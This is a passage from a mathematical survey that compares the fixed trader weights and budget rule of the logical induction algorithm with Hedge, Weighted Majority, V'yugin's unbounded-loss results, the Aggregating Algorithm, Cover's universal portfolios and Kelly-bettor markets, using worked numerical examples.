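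LIA's own weights still affect the size of c. Let K be that single trader's place in LIA's list. With the paper's weights, the profit limit for this trader shows that c = 4^(-K)/1,000 is small enough, although Garrabrant and colleagues do not work out a constant. If the trader's program has 1,000 bits, K is at least 2^1,000, and the number of zeros right after the decimal point in c has at least 301 digits. If LIA instead gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(-ℓ), the same argument replaces K with 1,000, and c has about 600 zeros after the decimal point.

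### Issuing money over time

LIA gives every trader all its money at the start, split among copies with different budgets. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead give each participant a single account and keep adding money to it. Their agent makes a sequence of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The participants are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend one of the options each round and promise a reward for it.

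The agent holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.70 but has only 0.40, and another promises 0.60 and has 2. The second wins with a bid of 0.60. If the reward is 0.50, the winner has 1.90 left.

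Every hypothesis also gets an allowance in each round. The allowances have to meet two conditions:

- Each hypothesis receives an infinite amount over all rounds.
- The total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, tends to zero.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, each hypothesis i < n receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. This keeps the computation finite, because the other hypotheses have no money and the agent can ignore them.

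The first condition gives every hypothesis further chances. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the theory lets the agent keep rejecting it only if its losses in actual tests grow without limit. A hypothesis with a fixed amount of money could lose it all through bad luck and never be tested again. No account ever goes below zero, so the total amount by which the agent's estimates exceed the rewards is at most the money issued. Under the second condition, the average excess per round therefore can't stay above zero.

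Choosing the size of the allowance is similar to choosing LIA's weights. Under the example rule, ignoring the late start, hypothesis 10 first has 0.50 to bid in about round 3 × 10^21, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets both conditions and gives hypothesis 10 0.50 by about round 660, but the estimates can be further off. Over the first million rounds, the average excess can be up to 0.003 under this rule, compared with 0.00002 under the example rule.

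LIA couldn't issue money like this. Oesterheld and colleagues judge the agent by its average, so the total can grow without limit if it grows slowly enough, but exploitation depends on the total itself. If LIA kept raising its traders' budgets, the combined trader's possible losses would be unbounded, as they are with the weights 1/(b(b+1)), and the dominance proof would fail.

In the auction, a low place in the list only delays a hypothesis, because it can bid its full promise once its account holds at least 1, however small its allowance is, whereas LIA multiplies a trader's orders by the same small weight forever. The auction can work with plain account balances because the reward arrives in the same round as the bid, but a trader in LIA may hold shares that never pay out.

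## Weighted Majority and Hedge

Unlike LIA, most methods for combining advice change the weights after every round. They were developed for a problem called prediction with expert advice, in which a learner tries to do nearly as well as the best of several experts without knowing beforehand which one that will be. An expert can be a person, a program or a fixed rule.

### Halving the weight of experts that err

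Littlestone and Warmuth's Weighted Majority algorithm (1994) predicts yes-or-no events. The experts start with weights that add up to 1. The learner gives the answer with more weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

Whenever the learner is wrong, experts with at least half of the total weight were wrong too, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. After M mistakes by the learner, the total is at most (3/4)^M. An expert that started with weight w and made m mistakes still has weight w/2^m, which cannot exceed the total. Solving w/2^m ≤ (3/4)^M for M gives

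M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂(1/w)).

If an expert with a starting weight of 2^(-20) makes ten mistakes, the learner makes at most 72. Although that weight is less than a millionth, it adds only 20 to the bracketed sum in the bound.

The learner may still make more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, and no method that commits to a single answer can guarantee fewer than twice as many. Suppose one expert always answers yes, another always answers no, and every outcome is the opposite of the learner's answer. The learner is wrong every time, while one of the two experts is wrong at most half the time.

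### Hedge and its bound

Freund and Schapire's Hedge (1997) removes this factor by letting the learner divide its stake among the experts in each round, in proportion to their weights. Each expert then has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the average of these losses, weighted by its shares. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and losses of 0.20 and 1, the learner loses 0.40. Hedge then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.

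The learner's regret towards an expert is its own total loss minus the expert's. If the expert started with weight w, then after T rounds

regret ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8.

The proof follows the total weight, as before. Each round multiplies the total by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Hoeffding's inequality says that if a quantity always lies between 0 and 1 and has average m, the average of exp(−η × quantity) is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8). Here m is the learner's loss for the round. If L is the learner's total loss, the total weight after T rounds is therefore at most exp(−ηL + η²T/8). The expert's own weight is part of that total, and it equals w × exp(−ηL′), where L′ is the expert's total loss. So

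w × exp(−ηL′) ≤ exp(−ηL + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

For w = 2^(-20), ln(1/w) is 13.86. Over T = 10,000 rounds, a learning rate of 0.105 makes the two terms of the regret bound equal, at 131.6 each. Regret is therefore at most about 263, or an average of 0.026 per round.

The ln(1/w)/η term measures how long a good expert takes to overcome a small weight. Suppose this expert never loses and all the others lose 1 every round. The expert has 3% of the total weight after 100 rounds, half after 132 and 95% after 160. The learner's total loss is about 132, nearly all of it before round 160.

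### Infinitely many experts

The proof doesn't depend on the number of experts, so it also works for an infinite list whose weights add up to 1. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the 20th expert has the weight 2^(-20) from the example. With the same learning rate, regret is at most 138 relative to the first expert and 790 relative to the 100th.

The learner can't consult infinitely many experts in a round, so the experts start one at a time, as traders do in LIA. The expert at place k starts in round k and counts as having lost 1 in each earlier round. The learner divides its stake among the experts that have started, so its loss is at most what it would be if the others had also taken part and lost 1. The late start adds at most k − 1 to the regret against the expert at place k, so the bound for the expert at place 20 becomes 282.

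A fixed learning rate suits only one length of game, because the term ηT/8 keeps growing in proportion to T. Chernov and Vovk (2014), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, give a method whose bound holds for every T at once:

regret ≤ 2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T.

It also covers infinite lists of weighted experts, as long as each round has finitely many possible outcomes. For ε = 2^(-20), the bound after 10,000 rounds is 1,445, compared with 263 for Hedge tuned to that number of rounds. The bound per round falls to 1.4% of a unit after a million rounds.

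The number ε is the combined starting weight of all experts that do at least as well as a given expert. If a thousand experts give identical advice, their weights add up, as the weights of repeated traders do in LIA.

### Updated weights and fixed weights

| | Hedge | Combined trader |
|---|---|---|
| What a member submits | A prediction or action for the round | A formula for its order at every price |
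| When its result is known | At the end of the round | When its sentences are settled, which may never happen |
| Its weight | Changes by a factor of exp(−η × loss) each round | 2^(-k-b) every day |
| How it gains influence | By losing less than the others | By ordering more shares |
| Limit on its losses | 1 in each round | b in total |
| Guarantee if its weight is w | The learner loses at most ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8 more than it does | The sum is worth at least w times its worth, minus 2 |

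A trader with weight 2^(-20) that buys one share a day adds about a millionth of a share to each day's combined order, even after years of profit. Its influence grows only if it trades more. With the same weight, the earlier trader that starts with 4 and stakes everything it has each day would have a weighted order of more than one share by day 14 if it kept winning at a price of 0.40.

Changing the weights from day to day would break the proof that the combined trader dominates its members. The proof adds up a member's trades over all days and then multiplies the total by the member's weight, which is valid only if that weight is the same every day. If a trader gains 10 on a day when its weight is 0.01 and loses 5 on a day when its weight is 0.10, the trader is 5 ahead, but its weighted trades have lost 0.40.

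LIA also has no score for updating the weights. Suppose a trader has bought five shares of an unsettled sentence at 0.40. It is 3 ahead if the sentence is true and 2 behind if it is false. A trader that sold the same shares is 3 behind if the sentence is true and 2 ahead if it is false. Hedge could not lower either weight until it was settled which trader had lost.

### Where Hedge needs bounded losses

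Hoeffding's inequality is the only step in the proof that needs the losses to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose two experts have equal weights and the learning rate η is 0.105. If their losses in a round are 0 and 1, the learner loses 0.50. The total weight falls to 0.95 of its previous value, which corresponds to a loss of −ln(0.95)/0.105, or about 0.487. The allowance of η/8 per round covers the remaining 0.013.

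If the losses are 0 and 1,000 instead, the learner loses 500. The total weight falls by at most half, because the better expert keeps all of its weight. A fall by half corresponds to a loss of only 6.6, which leaves more than 490 of the learner's loss unaccounted for. For losses between 0 and R, the allowance per round becomes ηR²/8, so a single round with a very large R makes the bound useless.

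No other algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. For any method of dividing a stake between two experts, V'yugin (2010), in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses*, constructs a pair of experts that makes the method do badly. In each round, the expert with the larger share takes a huge loss and the other loses nothing. Suppose the losses are 8, 72 and 648, each nine times the one before. The learner loses at least half of each, or 364 in total, while the expert that avoids the third loss has lost at most 80. The regret remains a sizeable fraction of all the losses so far, however long the game runs.

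Large gains cause a similar problem. V'yugin (2008), in *Prediction with Expert Advice in Games with Unbounded One-Step Gains*, considers learners that keep almost all of the best expert's gain when no gain exceeds 1 per round. Such a learner must put nearly its whole stake on an expert that is far enough ahead. Suppose the learner has gained 1,000 and has 2% of its stake on the expert that is behind. If that expert then gains 100,000 in one round, the learner gets 2,000 and ends with 3,000, about 3% of the new leader's gain.

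A learner that always kept half its stake on each expert would have at least 50,000. As V'yugin notes, this rule earns at least half of the better expert's gain if no expert ever loses, however suddenly the gains come. LIA's fixed weights work the same way. The combined trader gets the fraction w of a member's gains even if they all come in one day, whereas a learner that updates its weights can have the wrong weights on that day.

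Fixed weights alone don't help when experts can also lose. V'yugin's paper also covers pairs of experts in which one always gains exactly what the other loses. A learner with equal fixed shares then gains nothing, just as the orders of traders A and B cancelled in the earlier example. V'yugin also constructs pairs against which a learner that does well with bounded stakes loses almost as much as the sum of all the swings so far. LIA avoids both outcomes by combining fixed weights with a limit on each member's total loss.

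### When a guarantee is still possible

V'yugin recovers a guarantee using a method called following the perturbed leader. Always following the expert with the best record can perform badly. Suppose one expert's losses are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and another's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round on, the learner always picks the expert that is about to lose, so it loses 6 over those six rounds, while each expert loses 3. The method therefore adds a random bonus to each expert's record before picking the leader, so that nobody can predict the choice exactly.

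For non-negative gains, the guarantee depends on how large a single gain can be relative to the leader's total. If single gains eventually stay below 0.5% of that total, V'yugin's bound guarantees the learner at least 81% of the leader's gain in the long run. Without such a condition, the method's best setting guarantees only about 1.5%, while fixed equal shares keep half.

V'yugin's later result covers losses as well as gains. In it, the volume of a game is the sum of the largest gain or loss in each round so far. If the latest round's share of the volume shrinks towards zero at a rate the learner can compute in advance, regret divided by volume also shrinks towards zero.

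Suppose the largest loss in round t is t, so the volume after T rounds is about T²/2. With 1,000 experts and no gains, V'yugin's bound on expected regret is then about 15/√T of the volume, or 15% after 10,000 rounds and 1.5% after a million. If the largest loss is 10^t instead, the latest round always makes up about 90% of the volume, and the condition fails. The stakes of the earlier trader that buys 10^n shares on day n grow this fast.

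Even where the condition holds, regret itself can grow without limit, which would not be good enough for LIA.

### Slowly growing losses and an infinite list

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) combines infinitely many weighted experts whose losses grow slowly. The learner follows one expert per round and sees only that expert's loss. In round t, it has a probability of t^(-1/4) of picking an expert at random according to the starting weights, and otherwise it follows a perturbed leader.

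To estimate an expert's loss fairly, the learner divides the loss it sees by the probability of having tried that expert. In round 10,000 it explores one time in ten, so for an expert with weight 2^(-20) it would multiply the loss by about 10 million. These estimates could be arbitrarily large if weights were arbitrarily small, so Poland and Hutter admit experts gradually. If losses in round t can be as large as t^(1/16), an expert with weight w enters in round w^(-16), which is round 65,536 for a weight of 1/2 and about round 4.3 billion for a weight of 1/4.

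The regret after T rounds is then at most a constant times

(1/w)^22 + ln(1/w) × T^(7/8) × √(ln T).

Per round, this bound tends to zero for every expert, but very slowly. Apart from the logarithms, the second term falls like T^(-1/8), which is still 0.03 after a trillion rounds. For w = 2^(-20), the first term is 2^440, or about 3 × 10^132. Poland and Hutter can bring the power of T as close to 2/3 as they like, but only with a higher power of 1/w. The losses can't grow fast either, because their limit of t^(1/16) is only 2.4 in round one million.

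An earlier paper, *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, 2005), allows losses up to t^(1/8) for a finite list of n equally weighted experts, and the regret grows at most like n² × T^(7/8) × √(ln T).

Poland and Hutter let losses grow because some decisions affect later rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, defecting is always better in a single round, but cooperating is better over time against an opponent that copies the other player's last move. A learner that compares experts one round at a time never learns this. They therefore have the learner follow the chosen expert for longer and longer stretches, so the loss in a stretch can grow with its length.

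The experts can also be all programs, weighted by 2^(-length), as in Solomonoff's prior. Poland and Hutter suggest stopping each program after a number of steps that grows each round, such as 2^t in round t, which makes the method computable. In the long run, the learner then does as well per round as any strategy that stays within the step limit. They concede that these bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small sets of experts, because a good strategy of only 500 bits has a weight of 2^(-500). The bounds are this weak partly because the learner sees only one loss per round. When a learner sees every expert's loss, as in Hedge, the bound depends on the weight only through its logarithm.

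### Removing the term that grows with time

Hedge's learner loses the weighted average of the experts' losses, but in some games it can choose a prediction that loses less than that average. Suppose the loss is the squared error of a probability, and two experts with equal weights predict 0 and 1. One loses 0 and the other 1, so the average loss is 0.50. If the learner predicts 0.50, it loses only 0.25 either way. With a learning rate of 2, the total weight falls from 1 to 0.568, which corresponds to a loss of 0.283. The learner's loss is smaller than this, and the proof no longer needs to allow an extra η/8 per round.

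The Aggregating Algorithm, which Vovk introduced in 1990, uses this effect. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010), in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, restate its bound for countably many experts. For squared error with a learning rate of 2, and for some other losses with suitable rates,

regret ≤ ln(1/w)/η

at every T. For w = 2^(-20) and squared error, regret never exceeds 6.9. The method works only for losses that mathematicians call mixable, which include squared and logarithmic error but not absolute error. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, note that no strategy can guarantee this bound for other losses.

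Chernov and colleagues show that defensive forecasting, which sets prices that a known bettor can't profit from, gives the same bound and the same predictions. For each expert, they track exp(η × regret), which behaves like the money of a bettor who starts with 1. Suppose the learner gives an event probability 0.50 and the expert gives it 0.80, under logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome) with η = 1. The bettor's money is multiplied by 1.6 if the event happens and by 0.4 if it doesn't. These multipliers average to 1 under the learner's probability, so the bet is fair.

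The learner then chooses a prediction that keeps the weighted total of the bettors' money from rising, whatever happens. The total starts at 1 and never exceeds it, so a bettor with weight w never has more than 1/w. Regret is the logarithm of the bettor's money, divided by η, so it is at most ln(1/w)/η.

LIA's limit on a trader's worth also contains a factor of 1/w, by a similar argument. But the bettors here multiply their money each round, so even a limit of a million allows only a small regret. They need no budget rule, because multiplying a positive sum by a positive factor keeps it positive.

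### Advice that depends on the learner's decision

Unlike a trader, an ordinary expert needs an opinion about the event and has to announce a prediction before the learner does. Suppose each round brings a new pair of sentences like A and B in the earlier example, with "A or B" already proved and prices of 0.40 and 0.30. A trader can buy both and gain at least 0.30 without knowing which is true. An expert would have to give a probability for each sentence, and its probabilities could easily be worse than the learner's.

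Chernov and colleagues introduce experts who announce a rule instead of a number. The rule turns any prediction by the learner into the expert's own. They compare this to commercial banks that set a variable interest rate as a function of the central bank's base rate. In the example, the rule could be "if the two prices add up to less than 1, add half of the shortfall to each", which gives 0.55 and 0.45. The table adds up the squared errors for both sentences.

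| Truth | Learner's loss at 0.40 and 0.30 | Expert's loss at 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Only B | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| Both | 0.850 | 0.505 |

The expert beats the learner by at least 0.045 in every case. When the prices add up to 1 or more, the expert repeats them, so it never does worse.

Chernov and colleagues prove the same bound of ln(1/w)/η for experts of this kind if their rules are continuous. Without continuity, an expert could predict 1 whenever the learner's probability is below 0.50 and 0 otherwise. If the events always agreed with the expert, it would lose nothing, while the learner would lose at least 0.69 per round under logarithmic loss. LIA rules out the same problem with sentences like χ by banning discontinuous orders. Because the experts' predictions depend on the learner's, the learner's prediction appears on both sides of the condition it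 has to meet, so the Aggregating Algorithm needs a fixed point theorem, as the price setter does.

When the loss is the sum of two squared errors, the learning rate can be 1. If the expert above has a weight of 2^(-20), its regret bound is 13.9, so the learner's prices can add up to 0.70 or less in at most 308 rounds. In LIA, a trader with the same weight that buys one pair each time can be worth up to 3.1 million, so prices can be this low about 10.5 million times. A trader that raised its stakes as it won would reach the limit much sooner.

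Experts, like traders, can be allowed to sit out some rounds. Chernov and Vovk call such experts specialists, and compare the learner with each one only over the rounds in which it predicts. The regret over those rounds is at most ln(N)/η for N equally weighted specialists. An expert that can respond to the learner's prediction can in effect sit out a round by repeating it, just as a trader does by ordering nothing.

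All of these methods update their totals with the actual losses, so they have to learn after each round which of A and B is true. The trader never needs to know this.

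## Universal portfolios and splitting capital among strategies

When a fund divides its capital among several managers and then leaves them alone, the managers who do well come to hold more of the money, so their decisions count for more. The fund needs no rule for updating weights. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1991) applies this idea to an infinite collection of investment strategies. The starting shares are fixed, as in LIA, but the fund's wealth can grow at nearly the rate of its best strategy.

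### Constant proportions

Cover's strategies are constant-proportion portfolios, which keep a fixed fraction of their money in each stock by trading at the end of every day. *Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios* (Kalai and Vempala, 2002) gives an example with two stocks. One stock's price never changes, and the other's halves and doubles on alternate days. Anyone who holds either stock without trading has their starting money back every second day. A portfolio that is rebalanced each evening to hold half its money in each stock multiplies its money by 3/4 when the price halves and by 3/2 when it doubles, so it grows by a factor of 9/8 every two days. After 1,000 days it has about 3.8 × 10^25 times its starting money.

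Real stocks are less suited to rebalancing than those in the example, which also ignores trading costs. In Cover's tests on pairs of real stocks, volatile and uncorrelated pairs gained much from rebalancing, while a pair like IBM and Coca-Cola gained little. Nobody knows the best proportions beforehand, so Cover spreads the starting capital evenly over all possible proportions. With two stocks, a tenth of the capital goes to portfolios that keep between 30% and 40% of their money in the first stock.

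### Why the fund's wealth is an average

Suppose for now that the fund has only three managers, each starting with a third of the capital. One keeps none of their money in the volatile stock, one keeps half, and one keeps all of it.

| Fraction in the volatile stock | After day 1 (price halves) | After day 2 (price doubles) | After day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 120.4 |
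| 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Whole fund | 0.750 | 1.042 | 121.0 |

A single investor can match the managers' combined result by calculating what they would hold. On the morning of day 2, the managers would have 0.125 + 0.167 of their combined 0.75 in the volatile stock, which is 38.9%. An investor who starts the day with 0.75 and puts 38.9% of it in that stock ends the day with 0.75 × 1.389 = 1.042, the same as the three managers together.

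The same calculation works for any number of managers. Let S_n(b) be the wealth of portfolio b after n days if it starts with 1. Each day, the fund uses the average of all the portfolios, weighted by their wealth so far. Its growth factor on day n is therefore

(average of S_n(b)) / (average of S_{n−1}(b)).

Multiplying these factors over all days leaves only the average of S_n(b), because each day's numerator cancels the next day's denominator. The fund's wealth is therefore the average of what all the portfolios would have earned.

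### The guarantee against the best portfolio in hindsight

Let S* be the wealth of the best constant-proportion portfolio, chosen after the fact. With m stocks and n days, the fund ends with at least

S* / (n+1)^(m−1).

Cover's own bounds depend on how the stocks behave. Kalai and Vempala credit the bound given here, which holds for every sequence of prices, to Cover and Ordentlich. *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (2021), a survey, credits a proof shorter than Cover's to Blum and Kalai. A short proof can also start from a step that Kalai and Vempala use.

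Let b* be the best portfolio, with final wealth S* after n days, and let z be any number between 0 and 1. A portfolio that invests a fraction 1 − z of its money as b* does, and the rest in any way, has a daily growth factor at least 1 − z times that of b*, so it ends with at least (1−z)^n × S*. Such portfolios form a copy of the set of all portfolios, scaled by z in each of its m − 1 dimensions, so they make up a fraction z^(m−1) of its volume.

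With two stocks, a fraction z of all portfolios therefore has at least (1−z)^n × S*. The average of (1−z)^n as z runs from 0 to 1 is 1/(n+1), which proves the bound. With m stocks, the corresponding average is 1 divided by

(n+1)/1 × (n+2)/2 × … × (n+m−1)/(m−1).

There are m − 1 factors and none is larger than n + 1, so the bound follows.

For m = 2 and n = 1,000, the fund ends with at least 1/1,001 of S*. In the example with the halving and doubling stock, it ends with about 12% of S*, or 1/8.4, because many portfolios near half and half do almost as well as the best one.

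The full factor of 1,001 occurs in a betting market. Suppose two horses race every day for 1,000 days, a winning bet returns the stake and nothing more, and the first horse always wins. An investor who starts with 1 and always bets everything on that horse still has 1 at the end, while a portfolio that bets a fraction b on it each day has b^1,000. The fund ends with the average over all b, which is 1/1,001. Its combined bets put 1/2 of its money on the first horse, then 2/3, then 3/4, which are the probabilities that Laplace's rule gives.

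Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, prove that horse races like this are essentially the worst case. They also show that an uneven starting split, with more capital near the extreme portfolios, reduces the factor to at most 2 × (n+1)^((m−1)/2), which is 63 for two stocks and 1,000 days. The uneven split does worse on the halving and doubling stock, where it would be about 13 times behind instead of 8.4, because it gives less to portfolios near half and half. No method can do much better in the worst case, since a lower bound quoted by Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022) in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* gives a factor of about 40 for two stocks and 1,000 days.

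### Why the fund needs no budget rule

A constant-proportion portfolio divides the money it has and never borrows. Stocks can't fall below zero, so neither can the portfolio's wealth. A manager who starts with a millionth of the capital can lose a millionth and no more, and all the managers together can lose only the starting capital. If a strategy has a share w of the capital, then

wealth of the fund ≥ w × wealth of the strategy.

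Nothing is subtracted on the right, whereas LIA's inequality for the combined trader subtracts 2.

Borrowing would break this. Suppose a manager with 1 borrows 2 and puts all 3 into the volatile stock. When the price halves, the manager has 1.50 and owes 2, and the other managers have to make up the missing 0.50. But some short selling is safe. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) uses a Cover-style mixture over bets in both directions, limited to bets that cannot make wealth negative. For a share priced at 0.40 that pays between 0 and 1, a bettor with 1 can buy up to 2.5 shares or sell up to 1.67.

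Traders in a logical market have no such limit, since they can sell any number of shares they don't own. Closing prices also determine each stock manager's wealth every evening, whereas a trader's holdings can be worth different amounts in different plausible worlds. The earlier trader with a budget of 10 that bought ten shares of ψ has 15 if ψ is true and 5 if it is false. If a second trader keeps 10 in cash, the first owns 60% of their combined money in plausible worlds where ψ is true and a third of it where ψ is false. Weighting the two by wealth, as Cover does, would require choosing between these figures. Valuing the shares at the market's price for ψ would give a single figure, but that price may be wrong.

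The budget rule removes the first difficulty, and LIA avoids the second by adding up the traders' orders for shares, which doesn't require knowing anyone's wealth. LIA's combined trader is then a fund that splits its capital among copies of the traders. The copy of the kth trader with budget b starts with b × 2^(-k-b), for a total of 2 across all copies. In every plausible world, each copy's money stays at zero or above, and the fund has 2 plus the net value of the combined trader's trades. The price setter keeps that total below 3.

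The copy at place 1 with a budget of 1 starts with 0.25, so its money can grow at most twelvefold. Its profit therefore stays below 11, slightly less than the bound of 12 from the earlier inequality. Cover's fund has no such limit, because Cover assumes that its trades do not affect stock prices.

### Why the cost of mixing is logarithmic

Giving a strategy only a small share of the capital leaves the fund behind by at most a fixed factor, compared with putting everything in that strategy, and a strategy whose wealth compounds can make up any fixed factor. Suppose a strategy with a share of 2^(-20) grows by 1% a day while the rest of the fund stays flat. It has as much money as the rest combined after about 1,393 days, since 1.01^1,393 is about 2^20. If it instead earned 1% of its starting capital each day without reinvesting, it would need about 105 million days.

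In logarithms, the factor 1/w becomes a one-time loss of ln(1/w) over the whole period. For Cover's fund, regret in the logarithm of wealth is at most (m−1) × ln(n+1) for m stocks over n days, or 6.9 for two stocks and 1,000 days. That is an average loss of at most about 0.7% a day compared with the best portfolio, falling to 0.09% a day over 10,000 days.

Jézéquel and colleagues point out that this is the method of exponential weights. A portfolio's loss for the day is defined as minus the logarithm of its growth factor. Hedge with a learning rate of 1 multiplies each portfolio's weight by exp(−loss), which is the growth factor, so the weights are the managers' money. These losses have no upper limit, since a growth factor can be close to zero. The proof doesn't need a limit, because the total weight is multiplied each day by exactly the fund's growth factor.

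In LIA too, a trader gets past the factor 1/w quickly only if it reinvests its winnings.

### Bettors whose market is a Bayesian mixture

The strategies in a fund can also trade with each other, and their shares of the money then set the price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a market for yes-or-no events in which every trader follows the Kelly rule, staking the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. A trader that gives the event probability p and faces a lower price q stakes a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of its wealth. If p is 0.70 and q is 0.40, it stakes half.

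The price at which these bets balance is the traders' wealth-weighted average belief. Suppose one trader has wealth 0.75 and belief 0.40, and another has wealth 0.25 and belief 0.80. The price is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50, and each trader stakes 0.15.

| Trader | Wealth before | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Belief 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

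Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. If the prior probability that the second trader is right is 0.25, and the event happens, the posterior probability is 0.25 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.40. The market therefore behaves like a single Bayesian whose prior is the initial distribution of wealth, although no trader changes its beliefs. If both traders keep their beliefs after the event, the next price is 0.56.

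Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of events of any length, the market's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a trader who starts with a fraction w of the total wealth by at most ln(1/w). The bound holds because no trader can ever have more than the total wealth. They also simulated 100 traders with equal starting wealth and random beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, traders with beliefs near 2/3 had the most wealth, and the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly.

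A Kelly bettor whose belief in an event is below 1 never stakes everything on it, so one bad result can't ruin them. In practice, many Kelly bettors stake only a fraction λ of the recommended amount. This is the same as staking the full Kelly amount with the belief λp + (1−λ)q, a weighted average of the bettor's probability p and the market's probability q.

The result requires every event to be settled before the next round, since otherwise there is no new wealth to use as weights. It also requires traders to assign a probability to each event, which the earlier trader that buys both A and B does not do.

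### Whether split budgets add up

Splitting a trader's money among several accounts can be a disadvantage. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) studies this in markets where a program always offers to trade, at prices that move with each purchase. Each trader may lose at most its budget in any possible outcome, which is close to LIA's budget rule. A market is budget additive if two traders with the same beliefs, one with budget B and the other with B′, together move the prices exactly as far as one trader with those beliefs and budget B + B′.

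In some markets, splitting a budget among traders with the same belief can change the final prices. In one example, a single trader with a budget of 1.215 can move the prices all the way to its belief, but three traders with the same belief and the same total budget, trading one after another, stop slightly short. The table shows what each trader gains or loses in the three possible outcomes.

| Trader | Budget | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
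|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.090 | 0.45 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Second | 0.560 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 1.12 |
| Third | 0.565 | −0.565 | −0.28 | 0.82 |
| Together | 1.215 | −0.675 | −0.93 | 1.85 |

Each trader would lose its whole budget in its own worst outcome, but those outcomes differ. Together the traders can lose only 0.93, so 0.285 of their money is never at risk. Devanur and colleagues prove that markets made up of independent questions, each priced by the widely used logarithmic rule, are budget additive. Companies that ran prediction markets mostly used this design.

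In LIA, splitting one trader into two halves, each with half the orders and half the budget, changes nothing, because the budget rule depends only on the ratio of today's loss to the money left. Dividing money among traders with different orders can matter. If one trader buys a share of φ at 0.40 and another buys a share of "not φ" at 0.60, they risk 0.40 and 0.60 respectively. A single trader that bought both would risk nothing, because the pair costs 1 and pays exactly 1 in every plausible world, so it could buy a thousand pairs on even the smallest budget.

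### Computing the average

Cover's fund has infinitely many managers, and with many stocks the average over them is hard to compute. According to Kalai and Vempala, earlier methods took time proportional to n^(m−1) in the worst case for m stocks over n days, which is on the order of 10^27 steps for ten stocks and 1,000 days. Averaging randomly chosen portfolios doesn't help much, because the good ones can be as rare as one in n^(m−1).

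Kalai and Vempala instead pick portfolios with probability proportional to their wealth so far. Their program starts with equal amounts in every stock and repeatedly proposes shifting a little money from one stock to another. It accepts the change if the new portfolio would have produced more wealth so far, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the new portfolio's wealth divided by the old one's. This random walk approaches the intended probabilities quickly because the logarithm of wealth is a concave function of the proportions, so there are no isolated peaks where it could get stuck.

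The running time is polynomial in the number of stocks and days. Jézéquel and colleagues put it at about m⁴ × n¹⁴ steps per day for m stocks and n days. With ten stocks and 1,000 days, this is 10^46 steps, far more than the 10^27 of the older methods, although the new method's running time grows much more slowly as stocks are added.

Later algorithms choose each day's portfolio by optimization instead of averaging. The table omits constant factors, and the running times also omit logarithmic factors. The last column gives the value of the regret formula for ten stocks and 1,000 days.

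| Method | Regret | Time per day | Regret formula for m = 10, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio, by sampling | m ln n | m⁴ n^14 | 69 |
| Soft-Bayes | √(m n ln m) | m | 152 |
| Ada-BARRONS | m² (ln n)⁴ | m^2.5 n | 228,000 |
| AdaMix+DONS | m² (ln n)⁵ | m³ | 1.6 million |
| VB-FTRL | m ln(n+m) | m² n | 69 |

*Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2018) introduced Ada-BARRONS as the first method with logarithmic regret that doesn't use Cover's average. Its bound means little over short periods. Rebalancing to equal amounts every day guarantees a regret of at most n × ln m, or 2,303 in this case. The formula for AdaMix+DONS falls below n × ln m only after about 100 million days.

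Jézéquel and colleagues' method, VB-FTRL, matches Cover's regret up to a constant factor. Each day it picks the portfolio with the best past record after adding a penalty that keeps it away from extreme choices. In effect, this approximates the distribution of wealth by a bell curve. They say it can run on a personal computer with thousands of stocks and days. A simpler penalty, which other researchers had conjectured would be enough, can lead to regret that grows like 2^m.

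*Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists VB-FTRL and AdaMix+DONS as the two best trade-offs between regret and speed. VB-FTRL has lower regret, but its daily computation grows in proportion to the number of days so far, while that of AdaMix+DONS barely grows.

All of these shortcuts rely on wealth having a single peak across the possible portfolios. Portfolios with similar proportions earn similar amounts, so a program can estimate the earnings of millions of them from a few. But trading programs that differ by one bit may trade in completely different ways, so LIA has no comparable way to avoid running each one.

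### Strategies that switch

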